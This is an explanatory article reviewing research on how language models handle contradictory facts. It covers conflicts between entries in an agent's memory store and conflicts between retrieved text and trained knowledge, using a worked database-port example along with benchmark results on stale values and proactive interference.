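# How language models choose between contradictory facts retrieved from memory

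## What a model is given when its memory contains a contradiction

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its trained knowledge is whatever it can answer using only its weights, the numbers set during training. That is rarely enough for an agent, a program that uses such a model to work through long tasks with tools. It also needs information such as which server it set up yesterday or what a customer asked for in March. Developers therefore attach a store, a collection of notes outside the model that agents write to and search. Each retrievable note is an entry. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer, including retrieved entries.

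Sooner or later, two entries in a memory store will disagree. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that a store to which agents only append will fill with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions. This is a design argument rather than a measurement, but related problems are also reported in practice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns 14.7% of the issues it classified to memory and state management, a category that includes agents working from different versions of the same information.

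Several agents on a software project might share a memory store. Entry 12 reads "The staging database listens on port 5432." (A staging database is the copy a team tests against before release, and a port is the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections.) The entry is wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because 5432 is the default port for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Two later summaries copy the number. Entry 47 reads "Correction: the port is 5610." An agent then asks which port the staging database listens on.

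### From the store to the answer

What a model is given depends first on how facts were written to memory. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared three common methods: storing raw stretches of conversation, having a model extract separate facts, and having a model summarise each session. Only fact extraction included a check for contradictions, in which a model compares the new fact with similar stored ones, then adds it, updates an existing entry with it, or does nothing. The agent that wrote entry 47 only added it, so entry 12 and its copies stayed in memory.

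Such checks can fail. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the vendor of a commercial shared store, tested that store in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They found that its filter for near-duplicates could reject a contradicting entry before the contradiction check ran, because two contradictory sentences may differ only in a port number. Rewriting the notes as new evidence arrives can also leave errors in place. In a case from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance, but the agent observed a kitchen and an empty pot. The rewritten memory corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot, and several updates later the room was wrong again.

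A retriever then scores the entries against the question and returns the highest-scoring few, five in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. Word-overlap search, often with a formula called BM25, gives higher scores to entries that share exact words with the question. Embedding search turns the question and each entry into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between the question's list and each entry's list: cos(q, e) = q·e / (|q||e|). Neither score measures whether an entry is true or how old it is.

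Suppose a memory store has one entry saying the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one saying he rides for TotalEnergies. Both name Sagan, so a question about his current team matches both about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval with 468 questions about real facts that had changed. Embedding search ranked an old value first for 53.0% of the questions, and BM25 did so for 59.2%. The top five results included both a current and an old value for 97.4% of the questions with embedding search and 99.1% with BM25, so a model that reads five results will usually be given both values.

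Those entries all repeated the subject's full name, which real notes often don't. When Murshed replaced the name with a short form in every statement after the first, the share of questions where BM25 ranked the current value first fell from 40.0% to 6.2%. Entry 47 has a worse version of this problem, because it should have named the database but doesn't. Entry 12 contains the words "staging", "database" and "port" from the question "Which port does the staging database listen on?", but entry 47 contains only "port" of the three. Entry 47 may therefore never reach the context, in which case the model sees no contradiction and gives the wrong number.

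Yuan and colleagues attribute most wrong answers in their tests to retrieval, which failed on 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the set-up. The model had a relevant entry and still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8%. But this low error rate with one relevant entry is little evidence of how the model would handle two incompatible ones. The tests also used only one model and one set of long conversations, and Murshed objects that benchmarks of this type measure recall in general and include relatively few cases in which an old value competes with a new one.

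Software then pastes the retrieved entries into the context in some order, perhaps by search score or date, with or without showing the dates. Yuan and colleagues used a typically plain prompt, which contains the entries, the question, and a request for a brief answer based on the entries. It covers the case where the entries give too little information but has no instruction for entries that disagree.

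The model generates its answer from this text token by token. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software selects one. After "The port is", a model might put 60% on the start of 5432 and 40% on the start of 5610. The reader sees one number, stated without qualification, and can't tell that the probability was split.

Each of those predictions depends largely on attention, the weighting inside the model that determines how much each piece of earlier text contributes to the next token. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token it has read. At the latest position it computes a query vector q, compares it with a key vector k for each position so far, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. The weight on position i is exp(q·kᵢ/√d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions, where d is the number of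 components in q. The model then combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel, and each head learns its own way of comparing. Because the weights in a head have a fixed total, more weight on one of the four entries about the port leaves less for everything else. The calculation has no built-in step that checks which entry is true or which one replaced another, so if the model favours the correction, that preference must come from training.

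### Where the contradiction lies

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes contradictions between the context and trained knowledge, between two pieces of the context, and within trained knowledge itself. The port example plainly contains a contradiction between entries, and also something close to a contradiction with trained knowledge. No model learned the port of this particular database in training, but it did learn that databases of this sort listen on 5432, and entry 47 goes against that.

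Contradictions within trained knowledge show up when a model answers the same question differently when it is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces them mainly to conflicting information in the training data, and finds very few studies of them. Xu and colleagues report that clashes between context and trained knowledge have received by far the most attention. But an experiment in which one document contradicts a model's trained knowledge doesn't show what the same model does with two documents that contradict each other.

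Inconsistent vocabulary makes the borrowing harder. Xu and colleagues use "context-memory conflict" for a clash between context and trained knowledge, so "memory" there means the weights rather than a store. The "memory heads" in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) are likewise attention heads that promote what the model memorised in training. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) instead uses "memory" for an agent's saved notes, and so classes a clash between those notes and a file of operating instructions as a conflict within the context. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses "contextual knowledge conflict" for a clash between the prompt and the weights, while *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a clash between passages in the prompt. Older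 papers may follow *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which calls a conflict between the model and a document internal and a conflict between documents external.

### Four kinds of contradiction between entries

When two entries in memory disagree, the right response depends on why they disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 queries with their web search results, had experts label the type of conflict in each, and defined the response a sensible person would give to each type. Their scheme applies to a memory store with little change.

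If the world changed between the two entries, the later one is an update, and the model should give the new value. For example, sources count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage because they date from different times. An answer that presents an old value as current is stale. If the earlier entry was already wrong when it was written, the later one is a correction, and the model should give the corrected value and disregard the error.

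When two agents blame a slow nightly job on different causes and nobody has settled the question, the model should report both. Other contradictions are only apparent. Cattan and colleagues found search results that dated the arrival of Toyota to 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles described different events in the company's history. They treat answers as compatible if one person could accept them all at once. Differing port numbers meet this standard more often than one might expect. A database can listen on port 5432 inside its container while programs outside reach it through 5610. Both entries are then right, and the model should explain where each number applies.

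Wang and colleagues hold that a model should, without first sorting the cases, detect a conflict, point to the exact spot, and give the user both answers to choose from. This is reasonable for the conflicts they had in mind, between the prompt and trained knowledge, where often nothing in the text indicates which side is right. It is poor advice for entry 47, because another agent has already found the error, and an answer that presents 5432 and 5610 as equally credible ignores that finding.

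Models are imperfect at sorting contradictions by type. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a model the correct type raised the share of suitable responses by about 24 points in the tests of Cattan and colleagues. But the best system in that paper, Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the type correctly for only 70.0% of 406 queries. There is hardly any evidence about false sources, because the whole benchmark contains only five cases. Cattan and colleagues suspect there are so few because search engines push bad pages out of the top results. A store that agents write to freely has no such filter, so contradictions like the one in the port example may well be more common there than in the data researchers have studied.

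The distinction between an update and a correction is also the hardest to make. Suppose entry 47 had lost its first word and read only "The port is 5610." Someone may have moved the database last week, or it may never have listened on 5432. Yang and colleagues' rule is to ask whether each piece of evidence was true at some time. If 5432 was once the port, the new entry is an update; otherwise, it corrects an error in the old one.

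The current port is 5610 whether the port changed or entry 12 was always wrong, but the difference matters when an agent asks why last month's backup failed. If the port has changed since then, 5432 was right at the time and something else caused the failure. If entry 12 was always wrong, the port may be the whole explanation, and the two summaries are errors that other work may rely on rather than accurate records of their day. The rule is sound, but applying it requires knowing whether the earlier entry was accurate when it was written, which the bare entries don't show. Yang and colleagues could apply it because their dataset includes accuracy labels. An agent with only the shortened entry can give 5610 for today but should claim nothing about last month. The word "Correction" shows that entry 12 was always wrong, provided the agent that wrote it used the word carefully.

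### What the port example isolates

Each feature of the example corresponds to an influence that researchers have studied separately.

| Feature of the example | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|
| 5432 is the usual PostgreSQL default | Trained knowledge, which favours the wrong entry |
| Entries 12 and 47 give different values for one fact | Proactive interference: earlier values get in the way of recalling the latest |
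| Entry 47 may stand first, last or in the middle of the context | Position bias: preference for an entry because of where it stands |
| Each entry may carry a date | Date bias: preference for an entry because of its date, whatever its content |
| Three entries give 5432 and one gives 5610 | Repetition bias: preference for a claim because more entries contain it |
| Entry 47 opens with "Correction" but gives no reason and does not mention entry 12 | Wording, and whether the model notices the contradiction at all |
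| Several agents write to the store, and the summaries copied entry 12 | Whether agreement between entries counts as independent evidence |

The example deliberately leaves open whether the two summaries came before or after entry 47. If both came before, entry 47 is the newest entry and is correct, so a preference for recent dates helps. If an agent wrote one of them afterwards from an old copy of entry 12, the newest entry repeats the error, and the same preference makes the model choose port 5432.

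## When a retrieved fact contradicts what the model learned in training

Suppose the retriever returns only entry 47, so the context gives the port as 5610 and no entry supports 5432. The model may still answer 5432 because it learned in training to associate that port with PostgreSQL. Researchers have measured this failure since at least 2021, and their results have varied with the model and with how they wrote the contradicting passage.

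In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a question without a passage and record its answer, which they treat as the model's trained knowledge. They then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer, and count how often the model keeps its first answer, switches to the passage's answer or gives another. Many papers reduce these counts to a memorisation ratio, M = p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s is the share of answers from the passage. If a model keeps its answer on 20 questions out of 100, switches on 60 and gives another answer on 20, the ratio is 20 / (20 + 60), or 0.25.

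The ratio ignores the 20 other answers, so a model can appear to read the passage well when the passage has only confused it. The ratio also means little when the model had no real answer before seeing the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the questions with the lowest ratios include some whose original answer the model may never have known. Switching to the passage's answer on those questions isn't evidence that a passage can override trained knowledge.

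### From swapped names to coherent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program to alter passages that answered a question, replacing every mention of the answer with another of the same type, such as a person, date or place. They tested T5, which they first trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that T5 answered correctly from the unaltered passage, rather than asking it the questions without context. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but T5 still answered "Germany".

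After training on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had actually asked, T5 rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and in up to 75% after training on questions about news articles. Among versions with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, larger ones gave the original answer more often.

The model's reliance on memory came partly from how Longpre and colleagues had trained it. They gave T5 one retrieved passage per question, and when that passage was poor, T5 could learn to answer without it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a trivia set for a model trained with several passages per question. Longpre and colleagues also reduced the reliance on memory to negligible levels by adding altered passages to the training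 data.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models kept their trained answer because of how the contradicting passages were made. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the text supporting the original answer. One of their examples calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

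The researchers had ChatGPT write a complete passage in support of each false answer. In one passage, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a mention on the government's website. To check that each model's original answer was stable, they had the model explain it and dropped the question if the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation.

Models usually answered in line with these coherent passages. When the context contained two of them and no passage supporting the model's original answer, the memorisation ratio on questions about named entities was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its original answer, and most involved common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer.

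This overturned the earlier view that models stick to what they learned in training, but it doesn't show that the models accepted the retrieved fact as true. The prompt included an instruction to answer from the evidence given, so a model that names Néma may simply be following that instruction.

### Confidence and plausibility

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied what makes a model switch from its learned answer to the one in a retrieved passage. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places, each with a real passage, and changed the answer in the passage by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They also included the unaltered passages, which often correct the model's mistakes, because a model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score if all the passages were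 false.

| Model | Follows a wrong passage when its own answer was right | Follows a right passage when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct passages equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore resist errors without ignoring more good information.

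Models were consistently less likely to prefer the passage when they were more confident in their first answer. For the three models that expose token probabilities, Wu and colleagues plotted the probability of the first answer against the share of cases in which the model then preferred the passage. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, raising the first answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the preference for the passage by 18 percentage points. Even confident models often switch to the passage's answer, however.

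Models were also less likely to adopt implausible values. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg in the reference text, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no passage. It kept that answer when the passage said 300 mg, but it accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the true maximum. This is a problem for memory stores, because the mistakes that agents write into notes will more often be plausible, like 45 mg, than implausible, like 300 mg.

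A prompt that invited the model to use its own judgment made it less likely to follow the retrieved passage, particularly when it was confident. Adding four documents chosen for their similarity to the question reduced how often GPT-4o followed a wrong passage from 58.2% to 38.3%, and how often Claude Opus used a correct one from 90.1% to 77.8%. Results with a single passage may therefore overstate the influence of any one entry when an agent retrieves five.

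Wu and colleagues also tried a simple resolver. The model answers with and without the passage, and the resolver ranks its confidence in each answer against typical values for that condition, then keeps the answer that ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, though the model also kept more of its own wrong answers. The rule could do harm in cases like the port example, because a strong association between PostgreSQL and 5432 counts as confidence.

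### Do newer models behave the same way?

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, repeated the experiment with real web documents instead of edited ones. They used 81 yes-or-no health questions, paired with documents averaging over 2,300 words. GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.2% correctly with no document, 95.5% with a correct one and 42.3% with an incorrect one. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 77.5%, 97.5% and 64.5%. Incorrect documents evidently mislead models even when the text isn't invented for the experiment, although here too the prompt asked for answers based on the document.

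More recent models still mostly follow the context. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and two open models. They adopted the contextual answer in most cases on every dataset but one. GPT and Claude kept their trained knowledge more often than the others, while Gemini behaved more like the open models.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the context in 98.2%, 94.2% and 97.1% of cases, respectively, when a single prompt presented the conflict. When the conflict developed over several turns of conversation, the rates fell to 84.0%, 85.1% and 96.0%. The effect of confidence reappeared in the multi-turn version, where the rate dropped from about 95% to about 71% across the levels of certainty tested for both GPT-5.5 and Claude, but hardly changed for Gemini.

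Gemini can disregard a passage. When the prompt called for the model's own knowledge, Gemini followed the context in only 11.8% of cases. These experiments therefore measure, in large part, how the model interprets its task. The high rates of following the context may also be partly due to missing knowledge, since the three models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document.

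These results revise Wu and colleagues' findings for two of the three model families more than they overturn them. They cover recent commercial models, but not the latest releases. Neither study varies the implausibility of the retrieved value the way *ClashEval* did.

### Facts that change over time

A memory store is most useful for facts that change, so it matters whether a retrieved passage overrides trained knowledge more easily on those facts. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models resist the context more on changing facts than on fixed ones, but *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite, that changing facts are easier to update.

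They had measured different things. Marjanović and colleagues generated several answers with and without a passage, grouped the answers that meant the same, and compared the groups:

CP = (1/RU) Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ)

R is the number of groups without the passage, and U is the number with it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which increases as two probability distributions differ more, so a high score means that the passage greatly changed the model's output. Fierro and colleagues gave the model a sentence of the form "Imagine that the screenwriter of this film is Y" and counted how often it then completed the fact with Y.

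In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and then ran each method on the other paper's data. On the *MuLan* facts, changing facts were easier to override by both methods. The chat version of Llama 2, for example, adopted the new value for 52.4% of changing facts and 38.7% of fixed ones. On the *DYNAMICQA* facts, fixed facts were mostly easier to override by the success count. The same model adopted the new value for 26.6% of changing facts and 44.3% of fixed ones. The choice of facts thus explains more of the dispute than the choice of measure.

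The *DYNAMICQA* facts are also the weaker set for this purpose. Marjanović and colleagues inferred change from the number of Wikipedia edits, but an edit may only correct a spelling. Of their 2,495 changing facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, just one more than the fixed facts. Some of the questions are about who directed a film, which doesn't change. Fierro and colleagues instead chose kinds of facts that do change over time.

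That makes their conclusion the more credible one for the models they tested, but it may not hold for others. In the Gemma 3 family, Dey and colleagues found that facts that change over time were easier to update only in the 4-billion-parameter model. They describe the 1-billion and 12-billion models as showing the reverse, but those gaps are under one percentage point and are better read as no difference. The wording "Imagine that" also presents a fact as a supposition, whereas an entry in a store presents it as true. Dey and colleagues conclude that it remains open whether context reliably resolves such conflicts, which seems right.

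### When the weights hold both answers

Training text spans many years, so a model may have learned both the previous head of a company and the current one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that names the previous head lacks the newer fact or has it but still gives the older one. They tested four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

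A case counted as a conflict if the model gave the old name a higher probability than the new one under the plain question, but a lower probability under a dated question such as "As of 2022, who was …?" The new name also had to reach a minimum probability under the dated question, to exclude facts the model had never learned. By this test, between 4.1% and 10.3% of the facts a model could recover were in conflict, and the rates were highest for heads of state.

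The models preferred the old name for more than half of all records, but most of these outdated answers did not meet the definition of a conflict. For Llama 3.1, the 596 conflicts were about one in eight of the records where it preferred the old name. In the other records, the newer fact was too weak to pass the test, or the date did not elicit it.

In the conflict cases, putting a short date before the question recovered the newer answer 61% to 81% of the time, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact recovered it only 15% to 42% of the time. The date did well partly because Hossain and colleagues had selected these cases for responding to a dated question. The gap between the two prompts is more informative and suggests that agents should put the date in the question instead of asking for current information.

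They also copied the model's internal state at one upper layer from the dated question into the plain one, which switched the answer the model preferred in 72% to 85% of cases. *Where Knowledge Collides* also locates such conflicts in the final layers, though interventions there worked much less well on real facts than on invented ones.

Hossain and colleagues' results have two practical limits. They compared the probabilities of two specified names, but when they let the models write freely, no intervention consistently produced the newer name. Their detector also performed close to chance at predicting which questions would cause a conflict.

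### Subtracting the trained preference

If trained knowledge pulls the answer away from the context, one remedy is to measure that pull and remove it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, do this with context-aware decoding. At each step the model computes its scores for the next token twice, with the context c and without it, and the software combines them:

softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)]

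Here x is the question plus the answer so far, y is a candidate token, and a logit is the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. α controls the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Each token's final probability is proportional to p(y | c, x)^(1+α) / p(y | x)^α.

In this example, only entry 47 is in the context, each port number counts as a single token, and all other answers are ignored. The probabilities are invented, and α is 1, the value Shi and colleagues used for conflicts.

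| | 5432 | 5610 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without context | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability with entry 47 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weight: second row squared, divided by first row | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Ordinary decoding favours 5432. The corrected version favours 5610 because entry 47 quadrupled that number's probability, and the method weights that increase instead of the final probability. On passages with swapped names, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5, which was already trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Current models follow the context far more often than LLaMA did, so they have less to gain.

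If entries 12 and 47 are both in the context and the model again gives 0.60 to 5432 and 0.40 to 5610, the same calculation again selects 5610, which happens to be right. But the same probabilities would also have produced 5610 if 5610 had been the error and 5432 the correction. The formula treats the whole context as one block, with no term for individual entries or for which entry corrects which. It favours the answer the model would not have given without the context.

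When trained knowledge is neutral, the method only strengthens the model's existing preference between the entries. If the first row has 0.50 for each answer and the second still has 0.60 and 0.40, the weights are 0.72 and 0.32, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. If the model preferred the wrong entry, its answer is now more likely to be wrong.

Training a model to rely on its context also doesn't teach it what to do when the context supports two answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, found that Llama 2 gave the original and substituted answers almost equal probability, and then rewarded models for giving the substituted one. Their reward depends on the context supporting a single answer.

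### The port, and a fact with no default

In the port example, the model's answer depends on what the retriever finds. If it finds only entry 47, the evidence from recent models suggests that most would answer 5610, because that is a believable port number and contradicts only a general default learned in training. None of the experiments tested such a default against a note about one specific case, so we can only guess how strongly the default would affect the answer.

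If the retriever finds only entry 12, the context and trained knowledge agree on the wrong number, so comparing them can't reveal the error and the model has no reason to doubt it. If the retriever finds both entries, one entry and the model's trained knowledge both support 5432. Xie and colleagues found that models given evidence on both sides tend to prefer the side that matches their trained knowledge.

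Suppose instead that the entries disagree on the name of the nightly backup job, with "heron" in the old entry and "magpie" in the correction. Training gives the model no reason to expect either. The closest experimental case is the news questions in *ClashEval*, which GPT-4o answered correctly 8.8% of the time without a passage and 97.1% with a correct one. A single entry will nearly always decide such an answer. If the model sees both entries and wrongly answers "heron", the error must come from how it handled them, whereas a wrong answer of 5432 could come from the weights. Errors on FactConsolidation, a test in which later statements replace earlier ones, could also have either source, because the old values often match world knowledge.

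## When an old value and its replacement are both in the context

If the retriever returns both entry 12 and entry 47, the model has the correction in its context and only needs to use it. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) tests this step with FactConsolidation, part of its MemoryAgentBench set of memory tests. The model reads a long list of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and then answers questions about them. According to the prompt, newer facts have larger numbers, and the model should use the newest fact when facts conflict and answer from the list rather than from the real world.

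*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) traces the facts to MQuAKE, an older collection of invented edits to real facts, and notes that the lists contain both the original facts and the edits. For example, a list may include the statement that the official language of Japan is Japanese and, later, the statement that it is Swedish. The right answer is then Swedish. The lists hold between 455 and 18,332 facts. According to *MoM* (2026), later statements overwrite 55% to 63% of the distinct items. Some questions need a single fact and others need a chain of several, which makes errors harder to trace.

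The task is unambiguous. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that always choosing the highest-numbered fact gives the right answer, provided the facts have been read from the list accurately. A model that gives the old value has failed to apply a rule it was given.

### Swapping one statement

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used the shortest list and reconstructed the history of every fact in its 100 questions. In 74 of them, the fact had exactly one older value. For each of these, they built two contexts of four statements. The first held the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old one. They prompted the model to use only these statements, even when they contradicted ordinary world knowledge, and to treat higher-numbered statements as replacing lower-numbered ones.

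| Model | Correct without the old statement | Correct with the old statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

Both are open models from Alibaba. By the benchmark's scoring, all 50 wrong answers gave the old value. The two contexts were almost exactly the same length, so the content of the extra statement caused the drop in accuracy.

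The main caveat, which Poikarayil and colleagues raise themselves, is that the old values often match world knowledge while the new ones contradict it. Both models answered every question correctly when the context held only the newest statement and unrelated ones, so trained knowledge was not enough to cause an error unless an old statement was also present. But the experiment can't show whether old statements would cause as many errors if they didn't match trained knowledge.

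When the newest statement named Charles Darwin as the author of *Our Mutual Friend*, Qwen2.5 answered "Charles Darwin (incorrect, replaced by Charles Dickens)". The model had found both values but reversed their order. The benchmark still scored this answer as correct because it contains the newest value.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects the results. With an earlier prompt that encouraged the answer UNKNOWN, Qwen2.5 answered only 39 of the 74 questions correctly without the old statement and 9 with it. It answered UNKNOWN 34 times without the old statement and 38 times with it, so the contradiction made it hardly more likely to abstain. Poikarayil and colleagues then settled on a prompt without that option. They developed it on the same 74 questions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to new questions, but the comparison between contexts with and without the old statement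 is still fair.

### Retrieving more makes it worse

In another test, BM25 selected the statements, up to a limit of 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. Qwen2.5's accuracy on all 100 questions fell from 45% to 40%, 36% and 32% as the limit rose. Every set included the newest statement and, where one existed, the old value, so the larger sets did not lower accuracy by introducing the old value.

On this short list, the extra text seems to have hurt accuracy in general, since it fell by 13.5 percentage points on questions with an old value and by 11.5 points on questions without one. A longer list of 2,310 facts gives clearer evidence that old values were the problem. There, raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens cut overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 34.9% on questions with an old value but rose from 91.9% to 97.3% on the rest. An agent that retrieves more entries to be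 safe may therefore use the right one less often.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern with Mem0, a program that manages an agent's stored memories. When a stored memory conflicted with factual evidence, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 70.0% of the time if Mem0 retrieved only the evidence, 36.4% if it retrieved both, and 6.5% if it retrieved only the conflicting memory. The three groups contain different questions, so the comparison is weaker than one that varies what is retrieved for the same question. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes one FactConsolidation case in which the model gave the newest value after a background process had archived the old one.

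### Proactive interference

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts psychologists' experiments on proactive interference in people to language models. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "tools: plunger" and "landform: valley". Each of 46 keys receives between 3 and 400 values, interleaved at random with those of the other keys. After reading the stream, the model must report the latest value of every key. Because the values are ordinary words from the right category, training gives the model little reason to prefer one tool over another, which largely removes the main doubt about FactConsolidation.

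Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values:

A(N) ≈ a − b · log N

Accuracy thus falls about as much between 3 and 30 values per key as it does between 30 and 300. By 400 values, accuracy had dropped to zero for all but one of the mid-sized models, while the largest still did relatively well. The wrong answers were mostly the values just before the latest one when there were few updates, and came from further back as the number of updates grew. At the highest counts, models also gave words that had never appeared in the context.

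Adding values also makes the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. Every key had 125 or 350 values, and only the number of keys in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked about two keys and scored below 5% when asked about all 46, so length alone can't explain the drop. But this control varies how many answers the model must give, not how many old values each key has.

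In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control as part of CICM, their benchmark for updates within a context. They asked about a single variable and used unrelated lines to keep the prompts equally long. When nothing overwrote the variable, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly perfectly at every length.

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
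| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Old values lower accuracy at any given prompt length, and the effect is larger in longer prompts. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and two open models with about 70 billion parameters handled more revisions but still made errors at 64 old values. They made no errors on the matching prompts without overwrites.

The format of a test can hide how often a model answers with an old value. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B questions from another benchmark about preferences that had changed. It scored 69.3% when it wrote its own answers and 70.9% when it chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors in written answers but only 29.4% in multiple choice. The 82.1% is approximate because a model helped classify the written answers, but the gap is large.

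### Telling the model to ignore old values

Wang and Sun tried to stop models from giving old values by mistake simply by inserting instructions into the stream of updates. For example, they told models to forget all previous updates to a key or to pay close attention to what followed. At 100 updates per key, the instructions raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the instruction to forget made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. With that instruction, errors clustered on the values that came just before it.

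In another version, models first had to work out where the answer would be. They correctly placed it at the end of the stream but retrieved it no more accurately, so their errors didn't come from misunderstanding the task.

Wang and Sun improved performance by inserting a made-up exchange in which a user asks for the current values and the model replies, followed by a request to track a new batch of updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it. The break makes the model treat everything before it as a finished task. This doesn't suit a memory store well, because a later question may need the older material, and someone has to know where to put the break.

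Asking the model to reconsider may not help either. In every set-up in *MemSyco-Bench*, following up with "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy on questions that required choosing the valid memory.

### The first value is easier to recall than the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream, with 3 to 300 values for each of 46 keys. They asked for the first value of each key in one condition and for the latest in the other. Since the text was identical, any difference came from the question. They summarised each model's accuracy A, in percent, across all levels as an area:

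score = ∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest. The gap averaged 69.5 points but varied widely.

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

The gap comes from the longer streams. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% for both the first value and the latest. With 300 values per key, it was 24.6% for the first and 3% for the latest.

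When models failed to give the latest value, 56.1% of the errors were earlier values of the same key, and 42.5% gave no value at all. Only 0.2% were values that appeared nowhere in the stream. Among the wrong answers that contained a value, about 97% were old values of the right key. Chattaraj and Raj also report that more than 97% of errors showed no sign of doubt. Someone reading the output would notice a missing answer but couldn't tell an old value from the correct one.

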